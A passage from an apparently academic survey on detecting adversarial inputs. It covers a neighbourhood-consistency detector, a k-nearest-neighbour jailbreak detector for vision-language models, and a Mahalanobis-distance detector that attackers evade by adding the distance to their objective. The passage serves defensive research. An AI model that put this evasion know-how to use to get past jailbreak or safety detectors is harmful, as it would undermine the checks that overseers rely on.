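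The developers of two methods did test them against adaptive attacks. In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) use altered copies of the input as its neighbours. They check whether a self-supervised model, which is trained without labels, gives the input and its copies similar features and the same label. They report a large advantage over earlier detectors, especially under adaptive attack. The second method, the previous section's anomaly detector on DINOv2 features, looks for unusual objects and defects rather than adversarial changes.

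*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2026) applies a k-nearest-neighbour score to a model's internal features to catch jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make the model ignore its safety rules. The detector generalised well to types of jailbreak absent from its training data, but an attacker who knows the score could still design an input to lower it.

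*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images that an attacker has changed heavily while the network keeps its original prediction. On CIFAR-10, a detector that applies Mahalanobis distance, the weighted distance described earlier, to a network's features caught all of these images at a false positive rate of about 5%. Unlike the intrinsic-dimension score, this distance has a useful gradient, and when the attacker added it to the attack's objective, the new images evaded the detector completely. They also evaded a second detector fitted to different data, so the attacker needed to know only what kind of detector was in use.
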